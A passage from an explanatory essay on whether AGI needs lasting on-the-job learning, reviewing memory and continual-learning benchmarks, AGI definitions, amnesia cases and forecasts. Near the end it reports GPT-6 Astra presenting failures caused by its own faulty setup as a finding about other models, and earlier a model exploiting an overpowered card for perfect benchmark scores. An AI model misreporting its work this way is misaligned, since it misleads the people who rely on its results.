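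To compare tests with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the largest possible gain. Here that is 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 67%.

The tasks in a test of learning also have to share some structure that the agent doesn't already know, and the agent needs feedback that lets it work that structure out. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), a talk about the benchmark, gives the example of a series of competition mathematics problems. Such a series is not enough to test learning, because solving one problem need not help with the next.

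Gain can also mislead. A system that does very badly without memory can have a large gain and still be a poor choice, so both numbers matter.

### Ten plays of a board game

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a benchmark called EBR-bench. In it, agents repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models probably hadn't memorised it, and because a person can need dozens of plays to master it. Each play covers the first five days of the story, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and offers 21 objectives. The agents had the rulebook, a card database, a map and somewhere to keep notes. They knew that only the last fifth of their plays would count, so they could experiment in the earlier ones.

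In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over up to 30 plays. All three stayed far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat models from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

Much of the trouble came from one mechanic. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A deck has 24 cards, and Epoch AI's figures fit a loss of one card per round plus the fatigue:

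rounds per day = 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue per round)

An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds, while random play takes 3.5 and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each took 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds, and neither improved with practice. They also experimented little. There are 32 basic types of deck, but every model used a single type in at least half of its practice plays.

Epoch AI then gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggested that even excellent notes would not help much. Epoch AI later wrote a more specific guide, with step-by-step instructions, and found a larger effect. So the agents could use good notes better than the July result implied, but they were not writing such notes themselves.

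That summer, 15 people played under conditions as close to the agents' as possible, and two dropped out. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the best player completed all 21 objectives. Participants earned a bonus for completing 10, a level Epoch AI labelled "better than AI", and a larger one for completing 15, which it considered expert performance.

Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI's page of reports by Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's researchers, Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The card lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. Earlier models had played it without realising what it could do, but the best human player had also exploited it. Epoch AI banned the card in September and published its account in October. The ban makes sense for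 a test of broad learning, though people also learn on the job to spot tricks that everyone else has missed.

Epoch AI reports that frontier models now score above the human median on average and occasionally match the best person. To find out how much of this comes from practice, it calculates a learning score by taking an agent's better result from the last two plays of a ten-play run and subtracting its better result from a separate two-play run, in which it has to do well immediately. In July the learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten plays than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models completed two or three more.

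Most recently, Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten plays, and almost as much as people do. ("First" presumably refers to the standard setting, given Opus 5.5's earlier gain.) The July finding was therefore out of date by early December and is no longer good evidence that AI can't learn from practice.

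The comparison with people is rough. A person can't forget earlier plays and start again, so Epoch AI measured human learning as the difference between the last two plays and the first two. People knew that their early plays would not count, which may have made their improvement look larger than it was. But some already knew the game and had less to learn.

Technical settings can also matter as much as practice. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software condensed the model's history after 250,000 tokens than when it did so with the context nearly full. That is about 2.8 objectives out of 21, as much as most frontier models gained from practice in October.

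A more basic limit is that the agents replay the same five days. The result is good evidence that agents can now play better by accumulating notes, but it doesn't show whether an agent that has mastered this game would learn the next one faster.

### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (2026), published by ByteDance's Seed group in July, found steady improvement, while Epoch AI found none that same month. It contains 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games, which took human experts 57 hours on average. Agents worked on each task for at least 12 hours, testing their work as they went and submitting versions to a hidden grader that sent back scores or comments. The analysis covers five models and about 38,000 hours of work.

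Averaged over all the tasks, each model's score followed a curve called a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S(t) is the best score reached by time t, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of S_max, and β sets how sharply the score rises. If S_max is 60, t_mid is 3 hours and β is 1, the score is 30 after 3 hours, 40 after 6, 48 after 12 and 53 after 24. Each doubling of the time adds fewer points than the one before.

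*EdgeBench* offers an explanation. It treats a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes its neighbours easier to reach. If x is the share of the ceiling reached so far, the formula implies:

dx/d(ln t) = β × x × (1 − x)

Progress per doubling is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left.

The curve accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the averaged scores, which is less impressive than it sounds because the averages rise smoothly and other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well. The forecasts are better evidence, since curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point out of 100. Individual tasks were much less orderly, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and some reversals, so the formula would predict the course of any one project poorly.

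*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed has roughly doubled every three months among frontier models released since September 2025. But the trend covers less than a year, and the formula doesn't separate learning from starting ability. It sets the score to zero at the start, so anything a model could already do counts as very fast early progress.

It is also doubtful how much of this improvement is the kind of learning the dispute is about. A program that an agent has worked on for 12 hours should be better than its first draft, even if the agent has learned nothing that would help with another program. *EdgeBench* does report that one continuous run did better than several independent restarts, so the agents were using their experience and not just making more attempts, but they used it only within the same task. The curve also can't measure retention, because it records the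 best score so far and so never falls, even if the agent forgets something and its work gets worse.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) examined every file that an agent wrote while playing a set of puzzle games without instructions, to find out what the agent carries forward. Each game has several levels, and a strategy that works on one can fail on the next. The model's weights were frozen, and the agent kept its knowledge in notes and short programs.

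Across seven runs, the agent abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before a change of level. It rarely called an old script directly, because most contained details of the old level, such as the size of the board. In the most successful runs, it wrote new scripts that kept the general rules. In one game, its simulator for the sixth level reused five functions from the fifth-level simulator that described how the game worked, and replaced four that described the layout.

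Throwing scripts away was a reasonable way to learn, because the software kept a complete log of the game from which the agent could work things out again. The agent also kept notes, but it only added to them and never removed claims that had become false. Its worst mistakes came from reusing a number that was right on one level and wrong on the next. It eventually fixed this by rewriting the script so that it had to supply the number afresh each time.

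All of this happened within a single game. The agent couldn't see its files from other games, so the study doesn't test whether playing 24 games would have helped it with the 25th.

### When the work changes

CL-Bench, a benchmark by Asawa and colleagues, resembles a job more closely. Its six tests cover databases, software, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker, and each consists of tens of related problems. Conditions also change along the way. Halfway through the database test, for example, a migration renames tables and changes how some of the data is stored, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

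These are some of the results, in per cent. The score compares each system with GPT-5.4 without memory, which is set at zero, and the gain compares each system with itself.

| Type of memory | Model | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 |
| Notes the model writes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 |
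| Full history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Mem0 (retrieves relevant memories) | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| ACE (updates a playbook) | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| Notes the model writes | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The best system captured about a quarter of the possible improvement by keeping its full history in the prompt. ACE cost more than twice as much to run as Sonnet 4.6 with its full history and gained a third as much. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simple in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. Their table supports this for ACE and for written notes, but Mem0 gained as much as the full history did when both used the same model, and many of the margins of error overlap. The sequences were also short enough that keeping the full history was practical.

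The third row shows why the benchmark needs both numbers. Sonnet 4.6 with notes learned a good deal but scored barely better than GPT-5.4 with no memory.

Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when the agent has only older experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, once feedback from the new conditions arrives. Sonnet 4.6 with notes was the most stable system but adapted less well. Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6 with its full history adapted fastest. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so most of what they learned was useful only until the next change.

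Asawa describes a failure of each kind. In the sales test, an agent took its feedback to mean that its forecast was too high, so it lowered the forecast. It took the next feedback to mean that the new forecast was too low, and returned to the original instead of choosing a number in between. In the disease test, an agent dismissed relevant information in its notepad because it wrongly thought the information came from a different kind of study.

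These results are for models released by April 2026, and memory methods have improved since. On CL-Bench's database test, *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) raised an agent's pass rate from 39% without memory to between 61% and 73% with it, and cut queries per question from 8.8 to between 3.0 and 5.6. The best version checked the database directly when selecting what to store in memory.

Whether memory helps also depends on how closely the tasks are related. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary sequences of tasks in *AGENTCL* with sequences built so that solutions, evidence or methods from earlier tasks would be useful later. For instance, a coding agent might write a function that sorts dates and later need it in a larger program. The benchmark includes a second pass through the same tasks, to check what an agent kept, and held-out tasks, to check whether its experience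 transfers.

Memory systems differed clearly in how well they picked up new material on the specially built sequences, but barely differed on the ordinary ones. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often brought only small gains and sometimes made agents worse. The results from Shu and colleagues therefore give some support to both sides, because agents can build on their earlier work when the tasks are designed to make it useful, but real work doesn't come in that kind of order.

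Some of the harm comes from applying a useful lesson to the wrong problem. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) kept an agent's saved skills the same through 12 rounds of fixing code and changed only which problems could retrieve them. That alone determined whether a skill useful for one type of bug raised or lowered overall performance. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) found the same tension across four sequences of changing tasks. In each sequence, the method that learned most was less stable than the most cautious one. ReasoningBank, which retrieves a lesson only when the new problem resembles the old one, lost just 1.9 percentage points on other groups of tasks but improved by only 3.3 points on the current group, about half as much as a competing method. As EvoHarnessBench also found, freezing the weights does not remove the stability–plasticity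 trade-off.

A few tests on unseen tasks have gone better. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), an AI doctor worked repeatedly through 500 simulated cases and then saw 200 new ones. It passed 51 of the new cases with its memory and 36 without. That difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes measured, although the doctor did need fewer turns with its memory. The doctor also kept saving memories during the test, so it may have learned some of what it needed from the new cases themselves.

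In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), one agent repeatedly revised another agent's memory software. In the best run, the second round of revision added 7 percentage points on 86 held-out tasks, on top of the gain from the first, but the fourth round lost most of those 7 points. Another run stopped improving after its second round. Learning that compounds for two rounds and then partly reverses falls short of what premise 1 requires.

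### Puzzles that come back

Unlike these tests, *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares notes with trained weights. It uses puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. The results reported in November cover a sequence of 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule came up eight times, in short bursts separated by gaps of about 30 puzzles. The grid was new every time, so the agent could reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. Each puzzle had a label showing the agent which of the 25 rules applied.

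Feedback cost points. An agent paid one point for each demonstration of the rule and one for each wrong answer, up to eight of each, and failing the puzzle cost the full 16. An agent that bought three demonstrations and gave one wrong answer before the right one would spend 4 points, or 25% of its budget. Learning shows up as spending less:

share saved = (spending without memory − spending with memory) ÷ spending without memory

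After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues froze each system and gave it 100 new puzzles based on the familiar rules and 100 based on rules it had never seen. They used two main models, Qwen3.5 9B and the more capable GLM-5.3 Flash:

| What carried over | Model | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, replayed automatically | Qwen | 37% | −1% |
| Whatever the agent chose to save | Qwen | −1% | −1% |
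| Whatever the agent chose to save | GLM | 25% | about 0 |
| One checked program per rule, as instructed | GLM | 74% | 7% |
| GLM's notes and programs, with both models instructed | Qwen | 34% | about 0 |
| Weights trained to imitate GLM | Qwen | 57% | 29% |

The agents learned little when left to themselves. They were told that rules would reappear with new grids and that each demonstration would lower their score by a point. Yet both models did worse than a simple program that stored the demonstrations and replayed them. GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle type, but its software usually failed to show it the right one, as in the case Lorica described.

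Lenton and colleagues also ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three publicly available agent harnesses. In one, the agent never marked a note to be kept for later sessions. In another it saved only general advice, which made no difference to its spending. The third never moved anything into long-term memory. (Lenton's employer, Unify, builds agent systems itself, but none of these three.)

Asking the agents to save anything that might help made a clear difference in only one of the three harnesses, where GPT-6 Luna's saving rose to 42%. Lenton and colleagues got much better results with more specific instructions, which told the agents to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it and run it when the rule came back. GPT-6 Luna then saved between 62% and 72% in all three harnesses, and GLM saved 74%.

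The agents had the ability and storage they needed but lacked the judgment to use them. This result is better for the reply that agents can rely on notes than it looks, because a few sentences of instruction are easy to add. But somebody had to know in advance what kind of knowledge would be worth keeping, and in Patel's example, nobody can tell a new editor which lessons about the audience she will need.

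Instructions did not help with new rules. GLM's 7% was within the range of chance, and no method based on notes or programs saved a measurable amount. The people who wrote the puzzle generators built all the familiar rules from 160 basic operations, and the new rules draw on the same operations. Although a program for one rule won't solve another, an agent could in principle have saved useful pieces and combined them. No agent did so to any measurable effect.

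Training the weights did help. Qwen played the puzzles, GLM provided the action it would have taken in each situation Qwen reached, and a small adapter on Qwen learned to imitate those actions. The trained model solved 47 to 52 of the 100 puzzles with new rules. When it trained on two users' puzzles at once, with 50 rules instead of 25, its saving on new rules rose from 29% to 40%. Training on four users' puzzles brought no further improvement.

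Part of the improvement came from learning to operate the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness and 31 without it, so the harness lowered its score. With written instructions, it still solved only between 22 and 33 in the harness. The trained model solved many more than 33, so it had apparently also learned something about solving the puzzles in general.

The comparison between notes and weights is fairly direct, because the notes Qwen was given and the data it was trained on both came from GLM. GLM solved 98% of the puzzles in the sequence, but its notes and programs didn't help Qwen with new rules. The notes and the training data contained different information, though, because the notes recorded GLM's conclusions and the training data showed each step of its work. A more capable model might also get more out of the notes. The tests contain only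 puzzles of this kind, so they don't show what Qwen forgot.

The larger problem for the argument about AGI is that Qwen learned from a stronger model that had received expert instructions, not from its own successes and failures. A frontier model has no stronger model to imitate. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation, which need no stronger teacher, but neither worked.

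## Whether general intelligence requires lasting learning in the model itself

Premise 1 is that general intelligence needs cumulative learning. People who object to frozen weights usually add that this learning must happen inside the model, so notes, search tools and later versions of the model don't count. The evidence on notes is mixed. Agents can now get better at a board game by keeping notes, but in the Continual-ARC puzzles only training the weights clearly helped with new rules. How much this matters depends partly on what "general intelligence" means, and the main definitions treat memory very differently.

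### What definitions of AGI require

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call a system AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of more than a century of statistical work on human test scores and underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points:

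| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. Four of its points are for linking things, such as a user's preference and the situation it applies to. Three are for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three are for exact recall. In one sample request, a user asks the system to format a balance sheet to match a new standard that came up earlier in the week. Retrieval is a separate ability that covers how easily a system finds what it already knows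 and whether it makes things up.

GPT-5's total score was more than twice GPT-4's, but both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues think may be the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI.

An agent that keeps good notes could probably handle many of the sample requests. But Hendrycks and colleagues call long prompts and retrieval "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. They argue that long prompts require a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention, and fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They also argue that retrieval hides the lack of a memory that updates with experience. They suggest that long-term memory might instead be an adapter that continually adjusts the model's weights.

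Much of this is a prediction about performance, so tests can settle it. Claude models have since used a folder of notes to keep track of a game of Pokémon over thousands of steps. If a system with notes could do everything that a system that learns by updating its weights could do, it would be hard to say what ability it lacked. Notes can't yet do that, which is a better reason to withhold the points than where the system stores its information.

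The scoring also understates how important Hendrycks and colleagues think memory is. A system with no storage could still score 90%, though they warn that it would be badly impaired and recommend reporting all ten scores instead of just the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and uses averages that can penalise weak areas more heavily.

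The choice of average can greatly change GPT-5's total without any new evidence about what the model can do. The total falls from 57% to 49% if we take the square root of each score (as a percentage of the maximum), average the roots and square the result. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, gives 0% because one of them is zero.

Another kind of definition is based on learning. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzle tests, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence on its own, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

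This definition doesn't specify where a system must keep what it learns, but retention matters indirectly because it affects efficiency. Suppose a job takes 50 hours to learn and then consists of 100 one-hour tasks. A person needs 150 hours. A system that learned equally fast but forgot everything after each task would need 5,100 hours. If it wrote good notes the first time and could relearn the job from them in three minutes, it would need about 155 hours.

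Economic definitions of AGI don't mention memory. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but reject this approach because narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a definition based on tasks, in which AGI is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. On definitions like these, AGI requires lasting learning only if AI can't do the work without it.

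### People who cannot form new memories

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the lack of long-term storage to amnesia. People with severe anterograde amnesia can't form new lasting memories, but many of their other abilities survive, so their cases are a useful test of premise 1.

The best-known case is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed a large part of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. From then until his death in 2008, he formed almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. He could follow a conversation but forgot it soon after his attention moved elsewhere. Yet his IQ two years after the operation was 112, slightly higher than before. He also got better over several days at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although each day he did not remember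 trying it before.

Molaison never lived independently. Relatives looked after him for many years, and he later moved to a nursing home. At a rehabilitation centre he did simple work, such as mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, but after six months he still couldn't describe the job.

Molaison's case counts against the broadest version of premise 1. He could reason, hold a conversation and do crosswords, and few people would say that he lacked general intelligence. But someone who scored zero on storage and perfectly on everything else would get 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, short of their standard for AGI. That standard therefore requires more than people usually mean when they call someone intelligent.

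The case also supports the critics. Molaison could not hold an ordinary job despite his above-average IQ, which resembles Patel's complaint that capable models make poor employees. He had also been learning for 27 years before the operation, so his case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of new learning, but not that it can develop without any. This second point is only a weak objection to language models, because they also learn a great deal before developers freeze their weights, and the dispute is about whether they need to keep learning afterwards.

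Some people with amnesia live and work independently. The psychologist Barbara Wilson described a man known as J.C., who became severely amnesic after a brain haemorrhage while he was a law student. Over several years he developed an elaborate system of notes, recordings and alarms that helped him live alone and work for himself, although his memory had not recovered.

J.C. probably still relied on some lasting learning, because checking a notebook at the right moment is partly a habit, and people with amnesia can often form habits. A frozen model can't form habits while in use, but its developer can train it beforehand to consult its notes. The model can also read a month of notes in seconds. Amnesia is therefore good evidence that a capable mind needs some way to carry information forward, but much weaker evidence that the information has to be stored inside that mind.

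### One model or the whole system

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a person's memory can extend beyond the brain. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything important in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address that someone else would remember. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's memory as long as he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically.

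Some AI agents fail these conditions. In the case Lorica described, an agent's software loaded the right rule only about a quarter of the times it was available. Otto could not rely on his notebook if three-quarters of the relevant pages were missing whenever he opened it. Still, better software could fix this without changing the model's weights.

Science accumulates knowledge outside any one mind. No physicist knows all of physics, and none has to rediscover calculus, because books and papers preserve what earlier scientists worked out. By analogy, the thing that learns could be an AI model together with its notes, tools and successors. Notes would carry a lesson into the next session, and training on the accumulated text would carry it into the next model.

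Scientific writing accumulates because its readers retain what they learn from it. If scientists woke up every morning knowing only what they knew on the day they graduated, they would have to catch up on later research before doing anything new. If this took an hour a day at first, and each year's discoveries added half an hour, then after 18 years the reading would fill a ten-hour day and leave no time for research.

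A developer can train a new model version on what earlier versions wrote, so the new version does not have to read it all again. If new versions arrive before the reading becomes unmanageable, the system as a whole can continue to make progress. The objection therefore better supports a limit on how quickly knowledge can build up between versions than the claim that a single model must do all the learning. It is most serious for knowledge that never reaches the developer, such as how one firm works, because a new general model would still have to read all of it.

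Another problem with counting successive versions of a model as one system is that some of the system's intelligence belongs to the developer's employees, who choose training data, design tests and work out what went wrong. A reasonable rule is to count as part of the system only what operates without further intellectual help from people. An agent's notes and tools can qualify, but successive versions qualify only to the extent that AI does the work of producing them.

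AI can do a growing part of that work but not yet all of it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the nonprofit evaluator METR, also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

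### ARC-AGI-3 and whether AGI has arrived

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a frozen model can depend on what it carries forward. The benchmark consists of puzzle games, like those Wu and colleagues' coding agent played, in which a player must work out the rules and the goal as well as how to win. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take.

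Older models did extremely badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Astra did far better, and ARC Prize tested it with two ways of preserving information:

| Reasoning effort | Notes the model chose to keep | Reasoning state preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
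| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

In the first setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. In the second, OpenAI's software preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long histories. The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, so the gap between them slightly exaggerates the effect of memory. At maximum effort, preserving the reasoning added 36 percentage points.

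OpenAI saw a similar effect in an older model. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model generated to about a sixth.

In these comparisons, a system that keeps losing its earlier reasoning does much worse, so some lasting memory within a task is important. But Astra reached nearly 100% without training its weights on the games as it played. It kept its conclusions in its context, along with a compact notation it invented to describe each game's objects, rules and plans.

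Astra also learned the games efficiently. At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even once AI could solve the games. The result weakens the claim that AI always needs far more experience than people do, though Astra had already had a huge amount of training before it played these games.

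In September 2026, Astra became part of a dispute over whether AGI had arrived. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them in the first setup, using only the notes it chooses to keep. That requirement is demanding, since people don't have their reasoning erased between moves, but it tests whether a system can judge what will be worth remembering.

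Mollick came closer to saying yes in November, when he called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He had asked it to invent a business, reconstruct a famously difficult literature course and write games for a tiny keyboard. The model often performed at an expert level, but he doubted that it could run the business consistently without help.

Much of this dispute is about definitions. There is a strong case that Astra learns small games as efficiently as people do, and Fable 5.2 may nearly meet Mollick's standard for tasks on a computer. But Mollick points out that his definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Neither result shows that a model could start a job knowing nothing about the firm and still be improving two years later.

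### Proofs and freelance projects

The clearest achievements by AI without continual learning are in mathematics. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. OpenAI's AI also proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics of particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that the written proof is 1,147 pages long and that physicists affirmed a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

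Proofs from unreleased systems don't conclusively show what a model can do with frozen weights, because a laboratory can train a model while it works on a problem. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaProof at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, training it on variations of the contest problems. Even so, a proof found within three days makes it hard to argue that AI must learn on the job for a long time before it can produce important new knowledge.

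Mathematics is also unusually well suited to working from notes. Once a model has proved an intermediate result, it can write the result down exactly and use it later without repeating the proof, and most of the background knowledge is public. An editor's sense of what an audience likes can't be written down exactly, and most of the knowledge behind it isn't public.

The Remote Labor Index covers more varied work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. It contains 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare each AI result with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

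The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16% by mid-2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The top score rose sixteenfold in about a year, and this did not require models that update their weights on the job, so a lack of lasting learning can't have been the main obstacle to completing those projects.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the mid-2026 tests used better software around the models as well as better models. The result is therefore stronger evidence of what the whole system can do than of what any one model can do.

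Each project is also separate, and its brief describes what the client wants, so an agent gains little from remembering previous projects. A human freelancer often does better on a client's tenth project than on the first, but the index doesn't measure this improvement. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*, a researcher attributed many of the earlier failures to poor reliability, since agents could do parts of a project but often couldn't finish it.

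### Whether missing memory explains failures at work

AI has done less well on tests that resemble a particular job. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to automate his own work, and AI failed every task. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

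Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI could take over 65% of the work. But Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the company now partly automates that step.

In the November round, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

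A lack of memory doesn't seem to explain the clearest failure that Hong and colleagues describe from October. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Astra could have avoided this mistake without remembering an earlier project, by looking at the blank answers and checking whether its own setup had caused them.

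Another failure is harder to classify. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. The examples were available, so the model hadn't forgotten them. But the designer may have learned what to leave out through months of corrections, which finished charts don't show.

Mollick found a similar problem when Fable 5.2 reconstructed the literature course. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its next resembled a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not noticed any of them itself. Memory would not have helped with the first mistake, but an assistant that remembered Mollick's complaints could avoid making the same mistakes in the next course.

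Poor judgment is therefore a better immediate explanation for these failures than forgetting. METR's results fit this explanation, since besides failing to design useful evaluations, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

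The two explanations may still be connected, because people acquire much of their judgment through practice. A researcher who has mistaken a faulty setup for a discovery will probably check the next surprising result more carefully. Developers could teach the next model this habit by training it on many such mistakes, but that would not work as well for judgments that depend on a particular employer or client.

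Even a full simulated workday doesn't fully test whether an agent learns on the job. *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the benchmark's nine-hour days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If Fable 5.2 had the same chance of success every day, independent of the other days, it would complete all five days of a workweek only 16% of the time (0.696⁵ ≈ 0.16). A good employee's chance of success should rise as the job becomes familiar, and testing whether an agent's does too would require keeping the same agent in the same workplace for weeks.

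Epoch AI's tests could separate missing experience from poor judgment if skilled newcomers did the same tasks with the same files as the models. If most newcomers failed at first but succeeded after a month on the job, experience would explain much of the gap between the models and employees. If most succeeded on their first day, better memory alone would probably not bring the models up to an employee's standard.

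## What the dispute means for forecasts and safety

Believing that AGI requires lasting learning isn't enough to put a date on it. A forecaster also has to judge how soon developers could provide that learning, and how soon AGI would arrive if it turned out not to need it. For 2030, these judgments combine like this:

chance of AGI by 2030 = p × s + (1 − p) × u

Suppose p is the probability that AGI requires lasting learning, s is the chance that developers solve the problem and build AGI by 2030 if lasting learning is required, and u is the chance of AGI by 2030 if it isn't. With invented values of 60% for p, 30% for s and 70% for u, the probability of AGI by 2030 is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46%. Raising p to 90% lowers the forecast to 34%, while keeping p at 60% and doubling s raises it to 64%. Two people can therefore both think AGI probably requires lasting learning and still make very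 different forecasts.

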